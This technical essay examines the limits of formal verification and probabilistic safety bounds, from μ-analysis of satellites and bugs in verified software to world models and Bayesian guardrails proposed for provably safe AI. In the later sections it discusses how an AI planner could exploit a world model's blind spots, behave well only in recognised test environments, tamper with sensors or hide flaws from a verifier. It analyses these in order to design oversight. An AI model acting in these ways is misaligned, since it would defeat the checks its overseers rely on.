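The right side is the chance of seeing at most k failures if the satisfying share were exactly t. With two failures in ten samples, the bound is 39 percent at 90 percent confidence. Dividing by N makes the bound more cautious than necessary. Each sample passes or fails a fixed test, so the standard binomial calculation, which leaves out the division, is also valid and gives 55 percent. With thousands of samples, the two bounds differ by about one percentage point.

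The drone needed some policy that would reach the target safely with a probability of at least 0.9. The model had about 10,000 states and 900 random parameters, far too many for parameter lifting, and 5,000 samples took about nine and a half minutes. When all the modelled weather conditions were equally likely, the drone could meet the requirement on at least 90.6 percent of days, with 99.99 percent confidence. Applying the same method to the failures showed that the drone could not meet it on at least 5.4 percent of days. When wind from one particular direction was twice as likely, the 90.6 percent figure fell to about 77 percent. Only the weather probabilities had changed, so anyone who quotes such a figure has to say which weather assumptions it is based on.

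The result also assumes that the operator knows the day's weather before choosing a policy, so it does not show that any single policy works on 90.6 percent of days. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) look for one policy that works across environments. Because engineers may know even the sampled environments only from a limited number of trials, they learn an interval model of each one. They then compute a single bound on the risk that the policy falls short in a new environment, which accounts for both the limited trials and the limited sample of environments.

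*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses trials to narrow the range of the shared underlying parameters instead of estimating every transition separately, and reports substantially tighter results. In the valve example, if both signals have the same p, 1,000 trials of each amount to 2,000 trials of p, which reduces the margin from 0.043 to 0.030. The tighter range is unjustified if the signals have different values of p.

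### Dividing the parameter space with μ

For the Vega launcher, μ found a combination of parameters worse than any of the random samples, but could not show how likely it was. Probabilistic μ-analysis puts bounds on such probabilities. Engineers specify a range and a probability distribution for each uncertain parameter, and the software divides the space of parameters into boxes:

1. Test the system at the centre of the box.
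2. If it is stable there, use an upper bound on μ to try to prove that the whole box is stable. If it is unstable there, try to prove that the whole box is unstable.
3. If neither proof succeeds, split the box and repeat the procedure on the parts.
4. Stop when the remaining boxes are too improbable to matter, and label them undecided.

The chance of instability is then at least the probability of the unstable boxes, and at most the probability of the unstable and undecided boxes together. Unlike sampling bounds, these bounds have no confidence level, because the proofs cover every point in the decided boxes.

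Doyle's spinning satellite is simple enough to analyse by hand. It is stable exactly when 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + 101δ₁δ₂ is positive, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the errors in its two gains. Suppose each error is uniformly distributed between −20 and 20 percent, so that the possible pairs of errors form a square. The nominal satellite, at the centre of the square, is stable, but some others in the square are not. Splitting the square into quarters lets us prove stability for the two in which both errors have the same sign.

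| Number of equal boxes | Proved stable | Proved unstable | Undecided | Bounds on the chance of instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 50% |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 12.5 to 50% |
| 64 | 44 | 8 | 12 | 12.5 to 31.25% |

The exact figure is 20.4 percent, and smaller boxes would bring the bounds closer to it.

Researchers proposed the idea in the 1990s, but the early programs were too slow for practical use. Roos, Biannic and Evain describe a faster program called STOWAT (the STOchastic Worst-case Analysis Toolbox) in *A new step towards the integration of probabilistic µ*. It was developed at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Earlier versions could handle four or five uncertain parameters. The new one analysed a hard-disk drive with 23 of them in 19 seconds and left at most 1 percent of the space undecided. But for a missile with only four, up to 8 percent was undecided after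 seven seconds, and reducing this to 2 percent took almost two minutes. Roos and colleagues explain that the difficulty depends less on the number of parameters than on how many have a strong effect, since the program mostly splits boxes along those.

The main test used a model of a satellite with sloshing fuel and flexible solar panels. The model had 17 uncertain parameters, each able to vary by 11 percent. The test measured how strongly a disturbance could push the satellite off target, using the highest gain from disturbance to pointing error. The nominal gain was 0.0101. Testing 100,000 random samples took about 22 minutes and found a highest gain of 0.0111, so the design looked safe. A search based on μ took nine seconds and found a combination of parameters with a gain of 0.0289. At the critical frequency, the pointing error for that combination was about 15 times as large as in the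 worst random sample.

The answer from the random samples was correct. By the formula above, it showed with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.003 percent of combinations were worse than the worst one sampled, but not how much worse. With 17 parameters, a dangerous region can easily be this small. A region that requires each parameter to be in a particular half of its range makes up one part in 131,072 of the space, and 100,000 samples will miss it 47 percent of the time.

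STOWAT then took about 100 seconds to prove that the probability of the gain exceeding the nominal 0.0101 in the frequency range around this peak is at most 0.001 percent. The probability is far lower if the parameters cluster around their nominal values, and the program can recalculate it for a new distribution without repeating the μ-analysis. Roos and colleagues conclude that engineers need not reject the controller if they know the parameters well, but should otherwise improve it or measure the parameters better.

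All these probabilities assume that the 17 parameters vary independently, which is doubtful for some of them because the sloshing frequencies all depend on how much fuel is left. If several parameters tend to reach their extremes together, the dangerous combination could be much more likely than 0.001 percent. The μ-analysis that found this combination does not depend on the parameters' distribution.

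### The MicroCarb satellite

MicroCarb is a satellite built to measure atmospheric carbon dioxide. Engineers at the French space agency, CNES, had already validated its attitude controllers by evaluating many combinations of parameters and then running simulations. In *Attitude Control Laws Validation Through Probabilistic µ-Analysis*, Evain, Casati and colleagues (2023) repeated the early part of this work with the μ-based tools. Validation can take up to 80 percent of the development time for such a control system, so they wanted to know whether the tools would save time as well as give the right answers.

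In normal mode, the three uncertain parameters were the satellite's inertia and the frequency and damping of a vibration in the solar panel. The nominal loop tolerates a gain drop of about 50 percent. In the worst case, the limit is between 39 and 41 percent, which agrees with the earlier validation. The new tools saved little time here because only the inertia had much effect.

They were more useful for the orbit control mode, in which thrusters can set off vibrations in the panel and the time delay is also uncertain. The worst-case gain margin was between 13.1 and 13.4 decibels, compared with 14.6 for the nominal system, and the worst-case phase margin was between 53.0 and 55.6 degrees. The upper figure in each pair exactly matched the value CNES had found by the slower method. The μ-based calculations took 17.3 and 1.8 seconds.

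The CNES engineers had assumed that the worst case combined the lowest vibration frequency with the lowest damping, but the software found a slightly different combination. The correction made no practical difference, because neither quantity affects the margins much. STOWAT added curves showing how likely each margin is to fall below any given value, which Evain and colleagues suggest could help engineers choose between two controllers.

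Agreement with the earlier checks is good evidence that the tools work on a system of this kind, but MicroCarb had no worst case that the earlier checks had missed. To get usable results, Evain and colleagues also had to restrict the search to a range of frequencies, which they chose around the frequency where the nominal system had its smallest margin. For the phase margin in orbit control mode, the range was only 0.2 to 0.5 radians per second. The search would have missed a worst case outside that range. This is a real possibility, because for the satellite with sloshing fuel, the random samples suggested a worst case at about 0.5 radians per second, while the actual one was at 2.3.

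The tools also need a compact mathematical description of the uncertainty, in which each parameter appears as few times as possible. Such a description was easy to produce for the normal mode but hard for the more realistic model of the orbit control mode, so engineers still need some expertise to use the tools. According to Roos, Biannic and Torres in *STOchastic Worst-case Analysis Toolbox (STOWAT)*, Airbus Defence and Space and Thales were evaluating STOWAT in late 2025, and its developers hoped to license it to the space industry.

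## Assumptions that every model in the class shares

The models of the satellite with sloshing fuel differed in the values of their 17 parameters but used the same form of equations. Every class of models has shared assumptions like this one, and if any of them is wrong, the class may not cover the real system.

### What a proof adds to confidence

Let H be the hypothesis that the real system has the property, and let "covered" mean that the class covers the real system. Then

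$$P(H) = P(H \mid \text{covered})\,P(\text{covered}) + P(H \mid \text{not covered})\,P(\text{not covered}).$$

If the proof is correct, P(H | covered) is 1. The last term cannot be negative, so

$$P(H) \ge P(\text{covered}).$$

An engineer who is 90 percent sure that the class covers her system should therefore be at least 90 percent sure that the system has the property. She may be surer, because a system outside the class can have the property too.

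If the property is a limit on a probability, the same reasoning limits the overall risk. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most 0.22 for every model in a class, and there is a 10 percent chance that the class doesn't cover the system. Even if harm were certain in that case, the overall chance of harm would be at most 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 = 0.298.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this decomposition to reports that call a catastrophe extremely unlikely. Suppose a report puts the chance at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million. Almost all of that comes from the case where the argument is flawed, so a more precise calculation within the same argument would hardly change the total.

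The proof itself cannot make it more likely that the class covers the system. It is a theorem about the class, and it would be just as true if the real system were something else entirely. It can even count against the class. Let x be the probability, before the engineer sees the proof, that the class covers the system and the system lacks the property. The proof rules out this combination. If she learns nothing else from it, her new probability that the class covers the system is

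$$\frac{P(\text{covered}) - x}{1 - x},$$

which is never higher than the old one. With P(covered) at 0.9 and x at 0.05, it falls slightly, to 0.895. In the extreme case she has already seen the system fail, and the proof then shows that the class was wrong, as the stability theorems did for Rohrs's plant.

Supporting the class requires supporting each of its assumptions. If there are ten, and each has a 1 percent chance of being false, the class covers the system with a probability of at least 90 percent, however the assumptions are related. With a hundred such assumptions, this lower bound is zero. The engineer must also subtract the chance that the proof is wrong. Ord and colleagues consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable estimate, partly because hospitals get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. Checking a proof by machine makes such mistakes much rarer but doesn't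 improve the model.

Proving the property for a second, different class can help. If each class has a 90 percent chance of covering the system and their failures are independent, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one covers it. But if both classes contain the same false assumption, both may fail to cover it.

### Which assumptions stay fixed

| What stays fixed | How it can be wrong | What could expose the mistake |
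|---|---|---|
| The variables that the model describes | The valve sticks half open, and the model has no such state | A model with the missing variable |
| Which influences are independent | One power surge opens the valve and disables the closing circuit | A model of the common cause |
| Whether the laws change over time | A sensor breaks after the last trial | A model in which the parameters can change |
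| The boundary between the system and its surroundings | The network delivers a message twice | A model that includes the network |
| The translation of the goal into a property | A valve that never opens meets any limit on failing to close | A separately written specification |
| The proof tools | The verifier crashes and reports success | A separately written proof checker |

Mistakes about variables, independence, change over time and boundaries are all mistakes in describing the world, so a second model with a different structure can expose them, but only if its makers changed the assumption that was wrong. People who work separately can easily make the same mistake, as the students who wrote the anti-missile programs did.

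If engineers check a second model against the same property with the same software, the second check does not guard against an error in the property or the software. The same error can make both models pass.

### Bugs in three verified systems

Verified software provides some evidence about which assumptions fail in practice, because outsiders can both inspect the proof and run the program. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Each prototype keeps copies of data on several servers and came with a machine-checked proof that it correctly implemented its protocol, the rules by which the servers coordinate.

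The search took more than eight months. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, specifications and documentation, and wrote tests for anything that looked doubtful. They also used a fuzzer, a program that feeds software random or awkward inputs, to duplicate and reorder network messages, interrupt writes to disk and make the operating system return errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs known from unverified systems.

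They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Verdi's proof also did not cover memory use, and code generated from the verified part ran out of memory when a recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

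Two bugs were in specifications. One was in IronFleet's specification, which did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The program did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this behavior by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. No proof could have settled this disagreement, because it was about what the specification should require.

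The other three were in the verification tools. When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed, even if the program contained a plainly false statement. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues also found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, such a long search found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is good evidence that the proofs worked. Most of the bugs in the verified systems occurred in code and specifications that were usually only a few hundred lines long, which makes them a good place to concentrate testing.

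### Later cases

Later work found a similar pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in the proof language Lean. In 105 million fuzzing runs, another AI agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about.

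*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports some safety violations that existed only in the specification and some bugs that existed only in the program, where verifying the specification could not reveal them. The engineers found such mismatches systematically once they began to check whether the specification allowed the runs they had recorded, which is the trace conformance described earlier.

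*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries from one company. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, describes three of them. One specification used the wrong rounding constant, so decompressing 0 could give 832. The program was correct, so it could not have been proved to match the specification, but the build settings made the verifier accept that step without checking it. The same kind of setting let through a lemma that numbers up to 4,095 fit in a single bit.

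Bhargavan (2026) gives the developers' side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. In nine years, the older library HACL\* had two errors in its specifications. More often, users found bugs in the small amount of unverified code around the verified part. Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had found a bug in the newer library's verified code. Kobeissi's examples do not quite contradict this, because the two ML-KEM errors were in the specification and the code was correct. But a user who hears that a library is "verified" would probably assume that someone had run the proofs.

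Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, checked an announcement that 62 processor instructions had been verified. SP1 Hypercube produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly on a standard processor design, RISC-V. Gunton found complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions. Some of the other proofs were unfinished or missing, and some compared an instruction with the wrong part of the standard. One theorem assumed that the same number was both 0 and 1, which is impossible, so the theorem would be true however the instruction behaved.

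Another assumption hid a real bug. One jump instruction adds two numbers and should then set the last binary digit of the result to zero. SP1 left out this step, and the theorem assumed that the sum was already a multiple of four. The proofs were also meant to show only that SP1 accepts no incorrect steps, so they did not rule out that it would reject correct ones. SP1 crashed on some valid programs. Official tests that compare a processor with a separately written reference model exposed the mistake, and the developers fixed it.

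The program that checks proofs can itself be wrong. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Ramana Kumar discovered a bug in July 2026 that let Lean accept a proof of a false statement. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Kumar wrote a proof that exploited both the Lean bug and a different bug in nanoda. Using two checkers with unrelated bugs protects well against accidents, since an ordinary mistake is unlikely to trigger both bugs, but less well against someone looking for a proof that fools both checkers.

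It is less clear how much such bugs matter when nobody is trying to exploit them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing led developers to fix fifty bugs in the program analyser Frama-C, but expresses some doubt that bugs in verification tools pose much danger in practice. In the cases above, the harm to users came from unverified code and from what the proofs left out.

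### Weakening one assumption at a time

Engineers can look for the assumptions that matter most before anything fails:

1. List every assumption the proof uses, and find at least one model that satisfies them all.
2. Replace one assumption with a weaker one and try to prove the property again.
3. Record the new bound if the proof succeeds, or the counterexample if there is one. If there is neither, record the question as open.
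4. Restore the assumption and move on to the next. Afterwards, weaken several together.

The search for a satisfying model in the first step would have caught the theorem about a number that was both 0 and 1. Lean can help with the list by printing the axioms behind a theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, presents a very short proof that exploited a bug in Lean. The printed axioms revealed that the proof relied on Lean's compiler as well as on the usual axioms. The printout doesn't include assumptions written into the theorem itself, like the one about the jump instruction, so somebody has to read the statement too.

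*Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) describes how to find the parts of a model that a proof needs. The simplest method removes one part at a time, tries the proof again, and leaves the part out if the proof still works. A faster algorithm in the paper reuses information from the original proof. If a proof doesn't need a large part of the model, the property may be weaker than intended.

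A property can follow from any of several minimal lists of assumptions. Suppose a cooling system works if either of two pumps runs, and the model assumes that both do. The proof still holds if either assumption is dropped, so neither seems to matter, but it fails if both are dropped. This is one reason to weaken assumptions together as well as one at a time.

In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023), Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues automated the weakening for systems that move between discrete states. Their software finds the largest sets of transitions that can be added to the model of the surroundings while keeping the system safe. They tested it on models of two radiation therapy machines, the Therac-20 and the Therac-25. Both pass ordinary verification if the nurse always types the commands in the expected order. But if the nurse selects an electron beam, then goes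 back and changes to X-rays, the Therac-25 can fire before the part that spreads the X-rays is in place. The real machine had this flaw, and several patients died of overdoses. The Therac-20 tolerates the same sequence because its hardware blocks the beam. The analysis took less than five seconds for each machine.

The water tank described earlier shows what a record of weakened assumptions might look like. The tank is three metres deep, and its inlet shuts above two metres. Under the original assumptions, the water never rises above 2.5 metres.

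| Original assumption | Weaker assumption | Highest level (metres) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level rises by at most 0.5 metres a minute | It rises by at most r metres a minute | 2 + r | Safe for r up to 1 |
| The sensor is exact | It reads up to e metres too low | 2.5 + e | Safe for e up to 0.5 |
| The inlet shuts at once | It shuts up to k minutes late | 2.5 + 0.5k | Safe for k up to 1 |
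| No water enters while the inlet is shut | A leak adds 0.01 metres a minute | No limit | Full after 50 minutes from 2.5 metres, if nothing drains it |

The tank can tolerate small violations of the first three assumptions but none of the fourth, so the engineers should inspect the inlet for leaks before they buy a better sensor. It tolerates less when several assumptions fail together. If the inlet doesn't leak, the highest level is 2 + e + r(1 + k). If the water rises by 0.75 metres a minute, the sensor reads 0.25 metres too low, and the inlet shuts half a minute late, the formula gives 3.375 metres and the tank overflows, even though each value is only halfway to its own limit.

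The record does not show how likely a leak is, and it covers only the assumptions somebody thought to list. For instance, the software of Meira-Góes and colleagues adds transitions only between existing states in the model of the surroundings, using existing actions. It could find a dangerous order of keystrokes that the model includes, but not a key that the modellers left out.

Testing the goal requires changing the program instead of the assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of a verified program and reruns the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may be missing a requirement. The tool took between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average to rediscover the gap in IronFleet's specification, depending on which function they chose. To test the verification tools, they recommend making verification fail on purpose, for example with a program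 that contains a false statement, and checking that the tool reports the failure.

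## World models in proposals for provably safe AI

Most of the verified programs in the last section had one limited job, such as keeping copies of data on several servers. Some AI researchers want to prove something much broader, that an AI system acting in the world will not cause serious harm. Such a proof requires a model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, called a world model.

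### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which adds three components to an AI system. The world model predicts the consequences of any output the AI might give. The safety specification defines which consequences are acceptable. The verifier must produce a quantitative guarantee that the AI, or one particular output, meets the specification in the world model. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier must approve its outputs before they take effect.

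One of their examples is an AI that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce a pathogen or a toxin, and to accept useful ones. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The AI has to verify that the risk of each sequence it accepts is below a cautious limit. The world model is probably the hardest part, since nobody has a complete theory of which molecules make people ill.

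The guarantee can be a proof that harm never happens in the model, or a proved upper limit on its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of the upper limit that converges with more computation. This guarantee is weaker because the estimate may still be too low at any given moment.

The definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the world model to include all future effects that matter to the specification, and to over-approximate them where feasible. The membership assumption is therefore part of the definition, so proof alone cannot establish that a system qualifies.

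### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | What the guarantee still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the program | Whether new situations resemble the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The simulator's accuracy in new situations |
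| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed | Whether it also gives enough weight to the right model where scientists have none |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts' knowledge |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The laws, and the facts about the starting situation |
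| 5 | None, because the property must hold in every possible world | Nothing about the surroundings |

At level 5 the model class contains every possible world, so the membership assumption always holds. But hardly any claim about consequences is true in every possible world, since in some, switching on a lamp sets off a bomb. That leaves claims about the AI's own outputs, such as "it never sends more than ten messages a minute", and even these hold only if the hardware runs the program correctly.

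Level 4 is less secure than it sounds. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation. They expect real systems to mix levels, with stronger models for engineered parts such as sensors and weaker ones for society.

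### People as a set of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues would model people nondeterministically, as with the pedestrian at the road crossing, partly because an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Each person gets a set of possible behaviours, some of which may be random, and the verifier has to check the specification for every combination of people's behaviours.

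Suppose a household robot moves at 0.5 metres per second and needs one second to stop, and the model allows people to move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The gap between the robot and a person can shrink by at most 2.5 metres while the robot is stopping. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 2.5 metres, it will always stop before they touch. The proof covers a person who hesitates, turns around or walks straight at the robot.

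If people may also run at 6 metres per second, the distance rises to 6.5 metres, and the robot can hardly move in an ordinary room while anyone is there. If the designers exclude running, they are making an empirical claim about the people in the house.

The method is harder to apply to a system that gives advice. Somebody could misuse almost any true statement about chemistry, medicine or locks, so if the world model allows every possible response to advice, the method would rule out nearly all advice. The designers would have to predict which responses people will not make, and nondeterminism was supposed to avoid that kind of prediction.

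### What happens if the model is slightly wrong

Critics argue that the world is too complicated for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a guarantee can take the model's unreliability into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and a policy provably meets the specification in the model for n steps, the policy should meet it in the real world with probability at least

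$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

This is reassuring only for short tasks. If ε is 0.0001 and n is 10,000, the formula gives about 37 percent. At one step per second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours. A 99 percent guarantee over the same period would require a model that is wrong at most about once in a million steps.

The 37 percent is a lower limit, and the real figure could be much higher, because many errors in the model would do no harm. Errors may also cluster. If they all occurred in one run out of 10,000, the other 9,999 would have none.

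The formula also assumes that the chance of an error at each step, given that there has been none so far, is at most ε. A bound on each step's overall chance of error is not enough. If every run contains exactly one error, at a random step, then each step has a 0.0001 chance of error, but no run is free of errors and the guarantee should be zero.

An AI that plans with the model can also make errors more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy searches for actions with high predicted rewards, so it can find and exploit the model's blind spots. Suppose the model wrongly rates one plan in 10,000 as both safe and excellent. An AI that picks a plan at random will rarely choose one of these. But if it compares 20,000 plans and takes the highest-rated one, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one is wrongly rated, and the AI will probably choose it.

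The formula holds whatever the AI does if the model's probability for every possible next event is within ε of the real one in every situation the AI can reach. Nobody can measure this difference for situations that have not yet occurred. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut. The model has no data about the forklifts there, so it predicts that the shortcut is safe. Delgrange proposes re-estimating the model's error as the robot's behaviour changes, and marking such routes as uncertified until there are enough data.

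Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. With ε at 0.0001, the guarantee for a period of 100 steps is 99 percent. Over a hundred such periods in a row, it falls back to 37 percent, so shorter periods help only if somebody uses the breaks to find and correct errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system while it runs, as Smith and Doyle do, and would switch to a trusted backup if observations contradict the model. A self-driving car, for instance, needs a backup that can bring it to a safe stop.

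### A guardrail made of plausible theories

Instead of trusting one world model, a system can consider many and reject any action that a plausible one calls dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove a bound for a guardrail of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Start with a list of theories about the world, each with a prior probability, and update the probabilities as data arrive.
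2. Sort the theories from most to least probable.
3. Put a theory on a shortlist if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it.
4. Reject an action if any theory on the shortlist puts its chance of harm above a chosen limit.

Let π be the prior probability of the true theory. The proof first shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the updated probability of the true theory never falls below δπ. The reason is that one divided by this probability does not rise on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If α is less than δπ, the true theory therefore stays on the shortlist, since the combined probability in step 3 is never more than 1. As long as it is there,

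$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i\,\in\,\text{shortlist}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i).$$

Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of 1 percent and the designers want 95 percent confidence. Then α must be below 0.0005, and they choose 0.0004. At some point there are four theories left, and the AI proposes an action:

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of harm from the action | On the shortlist? |
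|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | Yes |
| B | 9% | 0.2% | Yes |
| C | 0.99% | 30% | Yes |
| D | 0.01% | 90% | No |

The average chance of harm over the four theories is 0.41 percent, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action with a 1 percent limit. The shortlist guardrail rejects it because of theory C. To get the action approved, the AI would need evidence that made C about 25 times less probable.

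The designers cannot calculate the right α, because they don't know which theory is true and so don't know its prior probability. If the prior halves with every additional bit of description, a true theory that takes 100 extra bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. An α small enough to keep that theory would also keep almost every other theory that the data had not decisively refuted.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit that explodes if a reward is too high. Ten yes-or-no features describe each of ten arms, and an unknown list determines which features add to the reward. The AI started with all 1,024 possible lists equally probable, so the true one was always among its theories. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but earned little reward. The theorem covers only these most cautious versions, because 95 percent confidence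 requires α to be below 0.00005. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average.

Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit the total risk. If every action has a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93 percent.

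The guardrail's caution is useful when data cannot distinguish between two theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record harm. Their predictions match as long as the sensors work, so data from working sensors cannot favour either. With a small enough α, both are likely to remain on the shortlist. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

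### If no theory on the list is true

The theorem requires the list to contain the true theory. If the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the probabilities concentrate on the theories that best predict the data overall. Such a theory can be right about nearly everything the AI has observed and badly wrong about a rare kind of harm. The shortlist then gives no protection, because every theory on it may be wrong in the same way.

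Bengio and colleagues list partial theories among the open problems, since a complete theory of everything the AI observes would be too large to compute with. In *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, Burgess and Cohen develop theories that don't have to predict every observation. A weather model, for example, is active only when the next observation concerns the weather. They report a proof that if the list contains an accurate partial model, the combined predictions become accurate whenever that model is active. They also state a bound on harm that holds at those times, but had not yet proved that it becomes tight as data accumulate.

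This weakens the assumption, because an accurate model of the weather is easier to find than an accurate model of everything. Infra-Bayesian learners similarly relax realizability. But the theorem does not limit damage that an action causes through a process that no accurate model on the list describes.

### Ensembles of learned world models

Engineers who train AI systems usually rely on something simpler, an ensemble of perhaps five neural networks that each predict what will happen next. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes how planners treat disagreement among the networks as a sign that the networks are extrapolating beyond their training data. A designer could also reject any action that one of the networks predicts to be dangerous. This rule resembles the shortlist guardrail, but the theorem doesn't apply because there is usually no reason to think any of the networks is true.

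Tests in 2026 found that disagreement among an ensemble's members is often a poor guide to its error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a published ensemble for predicting a robot's movements, whose members share part of their network. Replacing them with independently trained members roughly halved the overconfidence, but the error bars were still about 5.2 times too narrow for predictions 100 steps ahead. Only 15 percent of outcomes fell within a range that should have contained 68 percent.

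Disagreement between models can also fail as a warning of error where it matters most. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the correlation between disagreement and error among five world models was 0.68 when a policy trained for the task chose the actions, but almost zero (0.03) when the actions were random. *Biased Dreams* (2026) reports a similar failure over long predictions in a widely used type of world model. Disagreement about single steps stopped tracking the accumulated error, and the models overestimated rewards.

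*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. The networks agree wherever training forces them to the same answer, even if they still lack some information. Their disagreement elsewhere comes from the random values they started with. In a case that can be solved exactly, doubling the setting that controls this randomness quadruples the reported uncertainty, although the networks' information about the world has not changed.

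Results for language models are somewhat more encouraging. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) finds that disagreement among ensemble members shrinks slowly as models grow, by 17 to 37 percent for a tenfold increase in size. The errors that disagreement cannot detect, including those the members share, shrink faster. Disagreement therefore detects a larger share of the error in ensembles of larger models, though never all of it.

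*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) trains a model to estimate its uncertainty about each predicted state from its past experience, rather than inferring uncertainty from the predictions. The uncertainty accumulates over a long prediction. In experiments with four kinds of world model, the estimate rose when the environment changed, while earlier measures barely moved or fell. Agents that used the new estimate made safer choices. These experimental results don't bound the chance of harm the way a proof for a whole class of models would.

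### Tests in several simulators

Developers can also run an AI in several simulators and look for harmful behaviour in any of them. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that the value of this evidence depends on whether the simulator is independent enough of the system under test and covers the conditions in which people will use that system. If a robot's planner and simulator were trained on the same recordings, and none of them shows an obstacle hidden behind a parked van, the robot will pass the test but may still hit such an obstacle.

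The choice of simulators therefore matters more than their number. Wang and colleagues note that a simulator built from physical equations can have explicit conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its training data and how well it generalizes. One simulator of each kind would probably have fewer errors in common than two trained on the same videos.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that experiments cannot easily rule out the possibility that a system recognizes features unique to the test environment and behaves well only there. Adding more simulators doesn't help if the system can recognize all of them. A proof about every output the system could give would not have this weakness, but it would still depend on the world model.

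### Would a cautious verifier forbid everything?

A common objection to guaranteed safe AI is that worst-case reasoning cannot make up for a model that predicts badly. Suppose an AI writes software, and the world model can't tell programs with an exploitable flaw from sound ones. Under that model, any program might be flawed. A verifier that assumes the worst will therefore reject every program, and one that doesn't will let flawed programs through. The verifier can approve useful programs safely only if the model can recognize flaws. If a highly capable AI might be hiding them, recognizing them could take nearly as much skill as the AI has.

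Defenders of the framework reply that the world model has to predict only the things the specification depends on, and only for outputs the AI may produce. An engineer doesn't need to predict anything about a program's users to prove that it will never use more than a gigabyte of memory. People can also be sure of part of a situation when they know little about the rest. Somebody who has never seen a particular building, for example, can be confident that it has a door. These replies work well for narrow properties but are much less convincing for "no serious harm to anyone", because almost anything in the world could affect whether someone is seriously harmed.

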